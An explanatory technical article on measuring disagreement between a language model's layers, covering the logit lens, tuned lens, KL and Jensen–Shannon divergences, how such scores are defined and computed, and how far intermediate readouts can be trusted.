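# Measuring disagreement between the layers of a language model with KL divergence

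## How predictions are read from a model's intermediate layers

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed list of text fragments, the probability that it comes next. Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that computes these probabilities in a series of steps called layers. A large model has dozens of layers. The model's prediction is read after the last layer, but since 2020 researchers have also converted the intermediate results of earlier layers into predictions and compared them with the final one. They often measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Some researchers interpret a large divergence as a sign of disagreement within the model. Assessing that interpretation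 requires knowing what the layers compute and what KL divergence measures.

### From text to next-token probabilities

The fragments are tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and much of the early work used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each model splits text differently. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model, mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for the word "Colosseum". A predicted token is therefore often only the beginning or middle of a word, which makes it look odder than it is.

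The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. In the largest GPT-2 the list has 1,600 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. If $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}),$$

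where $F_l$ stands for everything that layer $l$ computes. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from the residual streams at earlier positions in the text (never later ones), and its feed-forward block then works on the one position by itself. Both add their output to the stream.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this by taking in a piece of information and adding its negative.

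After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities. It first normalizes the vector, that is, brings it to a standard scale. In the classic version, LayerNorm, this means subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset; Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that newer models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction of the mean. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by its output matrix $W_U$ (the literature also calls it the unembedding matrix), which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, the logit $z_v$. Finally the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

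$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. Together, these probabilities form the final distribution, and its most probable token is the top-1 token. The model computes such a distribution at every position of the input in a single pass. To write text, a program picks a token from the distribution at the last position, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

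Layers only add to the vector, which adds to the logits and so multiplies the probabilities. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked this out for the feed-forward blocks, ignoring layer normalization. If a block adds the vector $o$ to the stream, the probability of each token $v$ is multiplied by $e^{w_v \cdot o}$, where $w_v$ is the token's row in the output matrix, and the probabilities then rescale to sum to one. A single update can reorder the candidates. In one of their illustrations, "dog" rises from third place to first and stays there to the end, and in another, "cow" drops from first place to fifth.

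### The logit lens

The vector after layer 20 has exactly as many entries as the vector after the last layer, so the final normalization and the output matrix can process it just as well. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. One runs the model as usual and keeps a copy of the vector $h_l$ after the layer of interest. To this copy one applies the model's own final normalization, then its own output matrix, then the softmax:

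$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\big).$$

The result, $q_l$, is the intermediate distribution at layer $l$. At the last layer, it equals the final distribution. The method requires no training and does not change the model's computation. Applying it at every layer and position produces a grid of predictions.

The full model adds the outputs of all the remaining layers to $h_l$ before it normalizes, while the logit lens sets those outputs to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. An intermediate distribution is thus the prediction the model would make if no later layer contributed anything. The model never actually stops at an intermediate layer, and ordinary training scores only the final distribution, so nothing directly rewards sensible predictions at intermediate layers.

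A model's layers need not all use the same coordinates. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, but the logit lens would return gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, though the post does not test either. In some models the coordinates do drift, and for these Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer.

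### Entropy and KL divergence

Looking at the top-1 token in each cell of the grid discards most of the distribution. Two quantities from information theory summarize the whole of it. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution $P$ is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v).$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The maximum for GPT-2's vocabulary is about 15.6 bits.

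The KL divergence compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P$ will be the final distribution and $Q$ an intermediate one. Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", and pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens. The final distribution gives Rome 1/2, Paris 1/4, Milan 1/8 and Athens 1/8. At layer 20 the first two are the other way round: Rome has 1/4 and Paris 1/2. Milan and Athens contribute nothing to the sum, because their probabilities are the same in both, and what remains is

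$$\tfrac12\log_2 2 + \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac12 = 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25 \text{ bits}.$$

Both distributions have an entropy of 1.75 bits, so comparing their entropies would show no difference, even though the top-1 token has changed.

The KL divergence is usually interpreted as the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode tokens from the final distribution with a code designed for an earlier layer's distribution. Each code gives short codewords to tokens that its distribution makes likely and long ones to unlikely tokens. A code designed for the final distribution uses an average of 1.75 bits per token, while one designed for layer 20 uses 2 bits for the same tokens, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. In the common case where the final distribution puts almost all its probability on one token, the divergence is roughly the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability that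 the earlier layer assigned to that token. A divergence of 3 bits means the earlier layer assigned it a probability of about 1 in 8, and 10 bits means about 1 in 1,000.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. It also depends on the order of its arguments, so any score based on it has to fix that order. For example, if layer 20 had given Rome 1/8, Paris 1/2, Milan 1/4 and Athens 1/8, the divergence would be 0.625 bits with the final distribution as the first argument and 0.5 bits with it as the second.

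### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced its successor, GPT-3. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. After that came tokens of about the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and then increasingly good candidates, although some positions skipped a phase. After "GPT-3, an" the early candidates included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the model's beginning of "autoregressive", an earlier layer had "oreceptor" in first place, and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". Later layers did not always bring improvement in this sense. After "model with 175" the top-1 token was at one point "million", and the model ended on a comma, while the text in fact continues with "billion".

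By the middle layers, the token that the model finally ranked first had usually moved far up the ranking, even where it was not yet at the top. The KL divergence from the final distribution also shrank fairly smoothly over the layers, except at the very bottom. When the output matrix was applied to the raw input vector, the divergence was well above 30, where the plot's colour scale ended. (In bits, 30 corresponds to an average factor of about a billion between the two sets of probabilities.) Most of that gap was gone after a single layer. The author first described this as a jump away from the input followed by smooth progress, then added a correction after readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance and does not trace a path through any space. The jump was still there when measured against the input instead, but it was much smaller.

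The example most relevant to disagreement used a prompt that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. The prediction at layer 30 was therefore quite different from the final one, even though the task amounted to copying a word.

These observations come from plots of a handful of passages, without averages, and the author presented the lens as a partial view. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, applied the lens to GPT-2 on a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and saw the same gradual convergence. Some tokens converged much earlier than others. For example, the "in" after "figure" and the "of" after "field" ranked first from an early layer, and the later layers only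 made them more probable.

### Iterative inference

The name for this general picture is iterative inference: each layer takes a provisional answer and makes it a little better. The idea is older than the logit lens. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, developed it for image classifiers whose layers also add to a running vector. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) when the output stage acts directly on the vector $h$. For a language model this is the loss of the logit-lens prediction. If the updates are small, then approximately

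$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{L} F_j(h_{j-1})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{j-1}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Training lowers the left-hand side, and one way to do so is to make each product on the right negative. Each layer then moves the vector in a direction that reduces the loss. In their classifiers the products were indeed negative throughout, most clearly in the later layers. The early layers of some networks behaved differently: they changed the vector drastically, and removing them ruined the classification. Later layers made small corrections, many of them to images that had been just on the wrong side of the decision.

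Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time. Deleting any single layer other than the first barely hurt the model's predictions. This is good evidence that the layers improve the prediction on average, but the alignment was weak. The cosine between update and gradient never exceeded 0.05 in size, whereas an update pointing directly against the gradient would have a cosine of −1. The alignment is far stronger than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but most of each update still points in directions that, to a first approximation, do not affect the loss. An average improvement also does not imply that the prediction for a particular token gets better at every layer.

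A word that ranks at the top of a middle layer's readout may never have been a candidate for the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reads the middle layers with a refinement of the logit lens that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five while words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the readout. The readout switched to the next number only in the final few layers. A method that includes later words will naturally turn up some material of this kind, although the researchers report that their results held up qualitatively when they counted only effects on the present token.

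The size of the KL divergence does not show whether the later layers replaced one answer with another or filled in an answer where there was none. Suppose that layer 20 in the Colosseum example gave each of the four cities a probability of 1/4. Its divergence from the final distribution would be 0.25 bits, exactly the same as for the layer 20 that put Paris ahead of Rome. The divergence alone therefore cannot settle whether the two layers conflict or the prediction at layer 20 was unfinished.

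## How the divergence score is defined

"The KL divergence between layers" can refer to different quantities in different papers. *Lngram* (2026), which tests a memory module for language models, and *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) both plot the divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, but they put the two distributions in opposite order. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each layer with its neighbour. These choices would give different numbers even for the same model and text. A usable definition has to specify the order of the arguments, the reference distribution, the tokens included in the sum, and how to combine the values across layers and positions into one number.

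### Direction

With $P$ again the final distribution and $Q$ the intermediate one, the two directions are, in nats,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_v Q(v)\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ weights each token by its probability under the final distribution $P$, so it is large when the intermediate layer's distribution $Q$ assigns very little probability to a token that has high probability under $P$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ weights tokens by $Q$ instead, so it is large when $Q$ assigns substantial probability to tokens that have almost none under $P$.

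Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a final distribution of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an intermediate distribution that is uniform. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{1/3}+2\times 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{1/3}\approx 1.06-0.07=0.99,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{0.98}+\tfrac23\ln\frac{1/3}{0.01}\approx -0.36+2.34=1.98.$$

The second value comes entirely from the two tokens with low probability in the final distribution. If that distribution were even more confident, at (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001), the first value would rise only to 1.10 and the second to 5.04. When the early layer is uniform, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 nats for GPT-2, while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ has no upper limit. The two values swap if the early layer is confident and the final distribution is uniform, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$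 is higher in that case than when the early layer is uniform and the final distribution is confident.

A phrase such as "the KL divergence between the layer-wise distribution and the final distribution", from *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, could mean KL(layer‖final) or KL(final‖layer). The order matters most when the distributions are far apart. For small differences, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) approximates the divergence as half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. This approximation is the same in both directions. For example, if a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 produces a divergence of about 0.02 nats. The same shift between two very improbable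 tokens produces almost none.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

Some researchers avoid the choice of direction by using a symmetric measure. Wu and colleagues simply average the two KL divergences, which would give 1.48 nats in the three-token example. The average is symmetric, but it is still unbounded. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares both distributions with their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

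$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)=H(M)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q).$$

The JSD cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit, because $M(v)$ is at least half of $P(v)$ and at least half of $Q(v)$, so neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2. It reaches this limit only when no token has nonzero probability under both distributions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose the JSD over KL in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* because it is symmetric and bounded.

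Because the JSD is bounded, it changes little once two distributions are already very different. Suppose the final distribution gives one token a probability of 1. If an earlier layer's probability for that token drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the KL divergence from the final distribution rises from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but the JSD rises only from 0.689 to 0.693.

The table gives all three measures, in nats, for the final distribution (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and three different intermediate ones.

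| Intermediate distribution | KL(final ‖ intermediate) | KL(intermediate ‖ final) | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.28 |
| Leaning to another token: (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 1.10 | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| Confident in another token: (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 4.45 | 4.45 | 0.63 |

All three measures clearly identify a layer that assigned high probability to a different answer. With any of them, it is hard to distinguish a layer that only slightly favored a different answer from one that favored no answer.

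### What each layer is compared with

Divergence from the final distribution measures how far the prediction still has to go. Divergence from the adjacent layer measures how fast it is changing, which is what Wu and colleagues wanted to know. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, use adjacent layers as well, in models that describe images, and define a layer's stability as 1 minus the JSD from the layer before it. (With logarithms to base 2 this runs from 0 to 1. In nats it could never fall below 0.31.)

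The adjacent-layer version can miss a large change spread over many layers, because the KL divergences of the small steps do not add up to the divergence between the first and last distributions. Suppose only two tokens matter and the log-odds between them (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) move from −4 to +4 in sixteen equal steps. The model goes from 98% confidence in one token to 98% confidence in the other. Each step has a divergence of at most about 0.03 nats, and the sixteen sum to about 0.24, but the divergence between the first distribution and the last is 3.86 nats.

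*Listen to the Layers* (2026) defines one disagreement score between consecutive middle layers and another between the middle layers and the final one, but both compare the layers' vectors by cosine similarity, without converting them into predictions. Two vectors can point in quite different directions and still give the same top token when converted into predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) computes KL divergences between logit-lens predictions at every layer, but it compares two prompts at the same layer rather than two layers.

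The reference can also be a single token. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, replace the final distribution with a one-hot distribution, which gives probability 1 to the model's top-1 token $\hat y$ and 0 to everything else. Only one term of the sum survives, and the score becomes

$$-\ln Q(\hat y).$$

The one-hot score takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it may not reach zero at the last layer. In the Colosseum example, where the final distribution gives Rome a probability of 1/2, the score ends at 1 bit even though no later layer can change the prediction. When Brothers and colleagues asked GPT-2 to complete idioms, the score ended at 0.0024 after "great minds think" and at 3.89 after the single word "a". They wanted this behaviour because they were looking for uncertainty of any kind. It is a problem when comparing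 layers, because a high score can reflect an open-ended prompt rather than disagreement between layers.

The top-1 token can differ from the token that appears in the text when a program samples at random, so the researcher has to decide which to use. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the two are the same. Brothers and colleagues also tried the correct next word from their dataset as the target, which works for research but isn't available to a monitor at run time.

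### Which tokens enter the sum

On multiple-choice questions, many researchers look only at the answer options. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) subtracts the logit of "B" from the logit of "A" at every layer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that this difference is the log-odds of the two answers, because the softmax's normalizing constant cancels:

$$\ln\frac{Q(A)}{Q(B)}=\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\cdot(w_A-w_B),$$

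where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The sign shows which answer is ahead at layer $l$, and a change of sign between two layers means that the lead has changed. But the log-odds can be large at a layer where both answers have a probability of one in a million and the readout is really about something else. It is worth recording the total probability of the answer options alongside them.

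For free text, the natural choice is to compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary, but this means saving a lot of data. Qwen3-8B, one of the models Hu studied, has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Stored as 32-bit numbers, its distributions at all layers take up about 22 megabytes per generated token, or 45 gigabytes for a run of 2,048 tokens. Hu therefore saved only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer and position. To compare a layer with the final one, Hu took the union of their two lists, gave every missing entry a probability of $10^{-9}$ (the floor), rescaled both lists to sum to one, and computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ in nats.

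The floor can determine most of the result. Suppose an intermediate layer gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that is not among the final distribution's top 256. Apart from the small effect of rescaling, that token alone contributes

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-9}}\approx 10.0\ \text{nats}.$$

With a floor of $10^{-6}$ the contribution would be 6.6 nats, and with $10^{-12}$ it would be 13.5. The calculation does not use the model's actual probability for the token. Reversing the direction of the divergence does not help. If the final distribution gives 0.98 to a token that an early layer did not rank in its top 256, the contribution to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is about 20 nats, whether the early layer gave that token a probability of one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

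Rescaling can also distort the score when a layer's prediction is flat. Suppose the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and the final distribution puts 99% of its probability on 256 of them and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the rest. Suppose also that the intermediate distribution is almost uniform, and its top 256 tokens are all different from the final distribution's. Over the full vocabulary, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 4.6 nats, but Hu's procedure gives about 15.2. The intermediate layer's top 256 tokens held less than 0.2% of its probability before rescaling and hold practically all of it afterward, while the final distribution's probability for each of those tokens drops from about $7\times10^{-8}$ to the floor.

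Hu plots the average of these values against depth, and the general downward trend is probably reliable. A threshold in nats would be less reliable, because it would depend on the length of the lists and the floor as well as on the model. The JSD is much less sensitive to the floor, though rescaling still affects it. The token with a probability of 0.5 in the first example adds about 0.17 nats under any of the three floors. Merging all tokens that are not in both lists into a single entry also avoids the floor. This never overstates the divergence, but it gives zero when the lists have no token in common. The best solution is to compute the divergence over the full vocabulary while the model is running and save only the resulting number.

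In theory, the softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding can. The common 16-bit number format fp16 has no positive numbers below about $6\times10^{-8}$. If $Q(v)$ rounds to zero where $P(v)$ does not, the computed divergence is infinite. This rounding may explain the infinite values that *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* reports for the last layers of a Llama model, where the analysis had to use ranks instead. Working with log probabilities throughout prevents the problem.

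### From many values to one

A model with 32 layers that writes 500 tokens yields about 16,000 divergences. *Lngram*, *From Words to Amino Acids* and Hu keep the whole curve over the layers, which is the most informative option but can't be used directly as an alarm. Using a single layer is simplest, provided the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. Averaging over layers, as *Listen to the Layers* does with its cosine scores, dilutes a divergence confined to a few layers. A divergence of 5 nats at one of 32 layers and zero at the others averages to 0.16 nats.

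Taking the maximum keeps such an episode, but over all layers the maximum will usually come from the very bottom of the model, where the readout is furthest from the final prediction on almost any text. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the maximum within only one group of layers, to focus on a certain range of depths and limit the number of validation runs. It finds the layer in that group with the largest JSD from the final layer and subtracts its log-probabilities from the final layer's, aiming to make the output more factual. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, it searches the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half, and uses a validation set to choose the half. On TruthfulQA, a test of short factual answers, the highest group of layers did best in validation for all four model sizes, but on FACTOR, which uses longer passages, the lowest group did best.

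One can also reduce the curve to a single depth. Chen and colleagues define a token's settling depth as the first layer at which the JSD from the final distribution has fallen to 0.5 or below. They apply the threshold to the running minimum, the smallest value so far, so a later rebound has no effect. If the JSDs at four successive layers are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the token settles at the second of them. Hu's rule uses the top-1 token and requires it to stay the same from the settling layer onwards. If the JSD similarly had to stay at or below 0.5, the token would settle at the fourth layer. This difference matters for a monitor meant to detect reversals, because Chen and colleagues' rule misses cases where the prediction moves close to the final distribution, moves away and then returns.

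The scores for individual tokens must also be combined into one score for the response. Chen and colleagues report the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Unlike a mean of KL divergences, a share limits the influence of any one token. If 99 tokens score 0.1 nats and one scores 20, the mean is 0.3, three times the typical value. It also matters whether averaging comes before or after computing the divergence. To measure whether a readout favours certain words in general, Belrose and colleagues first average the distributions over all positions, then compute one KL divergence between the averages. This cannot detect disagreement at individual tokens. If a layer predicts Paris at one position where the model's final output is Rome, and Rome at another where the final output is Paris, the averages can be identical and the divergence zero.

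### One score in full

For each generated token, the following pseudocode computes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ in nats over the whole vocabulary at one fixed layer. This direction of the divergence gives little weight to tokens the model is unlikely to output, and it is the one Belrose and colleagues minimize when training the tuned lens.

```
Input:   a model with L layers, final normalization Norm
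         and output matrix W_U
         a text of T tokens; the model generated tokens s to T (s > 1)
         a layer l below L, fixed in advance
Output:  a score in nats for each generated token, and their mean

run the model once on the whole text
for t = s to T:
    h     = residual stream after layer l at position t - 1
    log_q = log_softmax(W_U · Norm(h))
    log_p = log_softmax(final logits at position t - 1)
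    score[t] = sum over all v of exp(log_p[v]) · (log_p[v] - log_q[v])
return score[s..T] and its mean
```

The position is $t-1$ because the model predicts each token at the position before it. Both softmax steps should use 32-bit numbers and the raw logits, before any temperature (a factor that sharpens or flattens the distribution for sampling) is applied. The normalization also needs to be stated, because Hu's formula includes it, while the formula in Chen and colleagues' paper applies the output matrix directly to the vector.

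Library functions can compute something other than the intended divergence. PyTorch's built-in KL function takes the logarithm of $Q$ as its first argument and $P$ as its second, the reverse of the usual notation, so swapping them gives the divergence in the other direction without an error message. By default, the function also averages over all entries instead of summing over the vocabulary, which makes the result for GPT-2 about 50,000 times too small. The option "batchmean" sums correctly but divides only by the size of the first dimension, so the positions must be in that dimension to get a mean per token. Chuang and colleagues plot their JSDs multiplied by 100,000, and readers need to know how the program summed such values to compare them with other published ones.

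Setting $l$ to $L$ exposes many of these mistakes. The intermediate and final distributions are then the same, so every score should be zero up to rounding. If it is not, the most likely cause is that the program has left out a normalization or applied it twice, since some libraries return the last layer's vector already normalized. This test cannot detect a swapped direction, but the three-token example can, because the function should return 0.99 for it, not 1.98.

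## Whether the intermediate readout can be trusted

A score of zero at the last layer confirms that the program is correct, but it is little evidence that the readout can be trusted at earlier layers. At those layers, the logit lens applies the model's output stage to vectors that this stage never received in training, so a large divergence may come from the readout rather than the model.

### Errors of the logit lens

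The logit lens gives sensible predictions from fairly early layers in GPT-2, but not in GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. nostalgebraist noticed this in 2021 and tried a variant that runs the model's last layer on the intermediate vector before reading it out. Even with this variant, GPT-Neo-2.7B gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 on a passage that Belrose and colleagues show. The logit lens also worked poorly on the multilingual model BLOOM and on OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of the layers of these two models, the top-1 token was often the input token. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", such a readout would rank "of" first. If it gave Rome a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the model's final output gave Rome a probability close to 1, the divergence would be about 10 bits, even though no layer had favored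 a different city.

One cause is that the vectors change their format with depth. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the vectors at each layer of Pythia 12B (which entries vary, and which vary together) and found that the matrices are less alike when the layers are farther apart. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. A few entries also have enormous variance at some layers but not at others, including two that appear at layer 4 in Pythia 12B. The final normalization divides by the spread of the whole vector, so a few huge entries shrink the contribution of the rest.

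The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence between the average final distribution and the average intermediate one was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits for the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models that differ in size by a factor of about 75. Because KL divergence is convex, the divergence between averages can never exceed the average divergence:

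$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar P\,\|\,\bar Q)\;\le\;\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

The mean logit-lens score at those layers must therefore be at least 4 bits, regardless of the text. A constant bias toward some tokens is enough to produce a score that high.

Belrose and colleagues also argue from the premise that a rational agent's beliefs should not change in a direction an observer can predict, since the observer could otherwise bet against the agent and win on average. Anyone who knows the bias of the logit lens can predict which tokens will gain probability by the last layer. So the sequence of logit-lens distributions does not record a rational agent weighing evidence, which would be the most convenient interpretation of the curve. This does not prove that the readout is wrong, because nothing guarantees that a model's intermediate states behave like rational beliefs.

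Comparisons between separate models help show how large the readout error is. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated divergences in bits per byte from the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version (one that has received further training), 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type, and 3.0 between adjacent layers of the same model read with the logit lens, with a standard deviation of 13 for the layers. By this measure, neighbouring layers typically differ more than two unrelated models do. It is hard to believe that the layers themselves differ this much, since deleting a single layer of Pythia 6.9B barely changes its predictions. Kishino and colleagues acknowledge that the readouts from shallow layers are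 very noisy. They suggest using the tuned lens instead, but note that trained lenses exist for only a limited number of models.

### How the tuned lens works

If the later layers' outputs, which the logit lens sets to zero, add up to something far from zero on average, the output stage receives a vector unlike any it normally gets. Belrose and colleagues first replaced the zero with a learned constant vector $b_l$. They then added a learned square matrix $A_l$, which converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

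$$q_l^{\text{tuned}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l+b_l)\big).$$

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant. Each layer has its own map, but the model's final normalization and output matrix are left unchanged. For the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 entries, the matrix $A_l$ contains about 2.6 million numbers. A separate output matrix for each layer would need about 80 million, and Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices take longer to train and often predict worse.

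Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimize the average divergence from the final distribution,

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q_l^{\text{tuned}})\big],$$

and leaves the model unchanged. The target is the model's own distribution and not the word that actually follows in the text, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model does not use. Every map starts as the identity, which makes the tuned lens equal to the logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total, where possible on held-out text of the kind the model was trained on. A full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

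On a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens, the tuned lens predicted the text better than the logit lens at every depth, and its bias was far smaller. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, and its performance dropped more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and the drop was −0.78). This is evidence that drift causes some of the logit lens's errors.

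People who monitor a deployed model often have a fine-tuned version of a public one, so they need to know whether a lens trained on the public model will still work. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it with Vicuna's output matrix on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On conversations, the LLaMA lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna. On general text it was worse by up to 0.3 bits per byte at the worst layer. They consider this difference small, and for looking at top-1 tokens it probably is. It matters more for a score in bits, because at roughly four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is more than 1 bit per token. It is also close to the 0.40 bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues found for the median effect of fine-tuning.

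### Does the lens use what the model uses?

A trained readout can predict the output from features that the model itself does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, measured by KL divergence, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could produce a vector that never normally occurs in the model. They then removed the same directions from the residual stream of the running model and measured how much the final distribution changed.

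At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. However, even directions with almost no influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

Removing a direction can change the lens's output and the model's output by the same amount but in different ways, for example by raising the probability of "Paris" in the lens and "Milan" in the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether the two outputs change in similar ways. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the vector's components along them with those from a random other text. They measured the resulting changes in log-probability in the lens and in the final distribution,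 giving more weight to likely tokens, and computed the cosine between the two sets of changes, which they call stimulus-response alignment. It was higher at later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

The experiments are good evidence that the lens depends on features the model also uses, at least in these two small models. They don't establish whether the probabilities in the readout describe the model's state at that layer, because the lens could use those same features to predict the model's final output.

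### The circularity of the tuned-lens score

The tuned lens is trained to minimize $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is also the disagreement score. After training, the score therefore reflects the part of the final distribution that an affine map could not predict from layer $l$.

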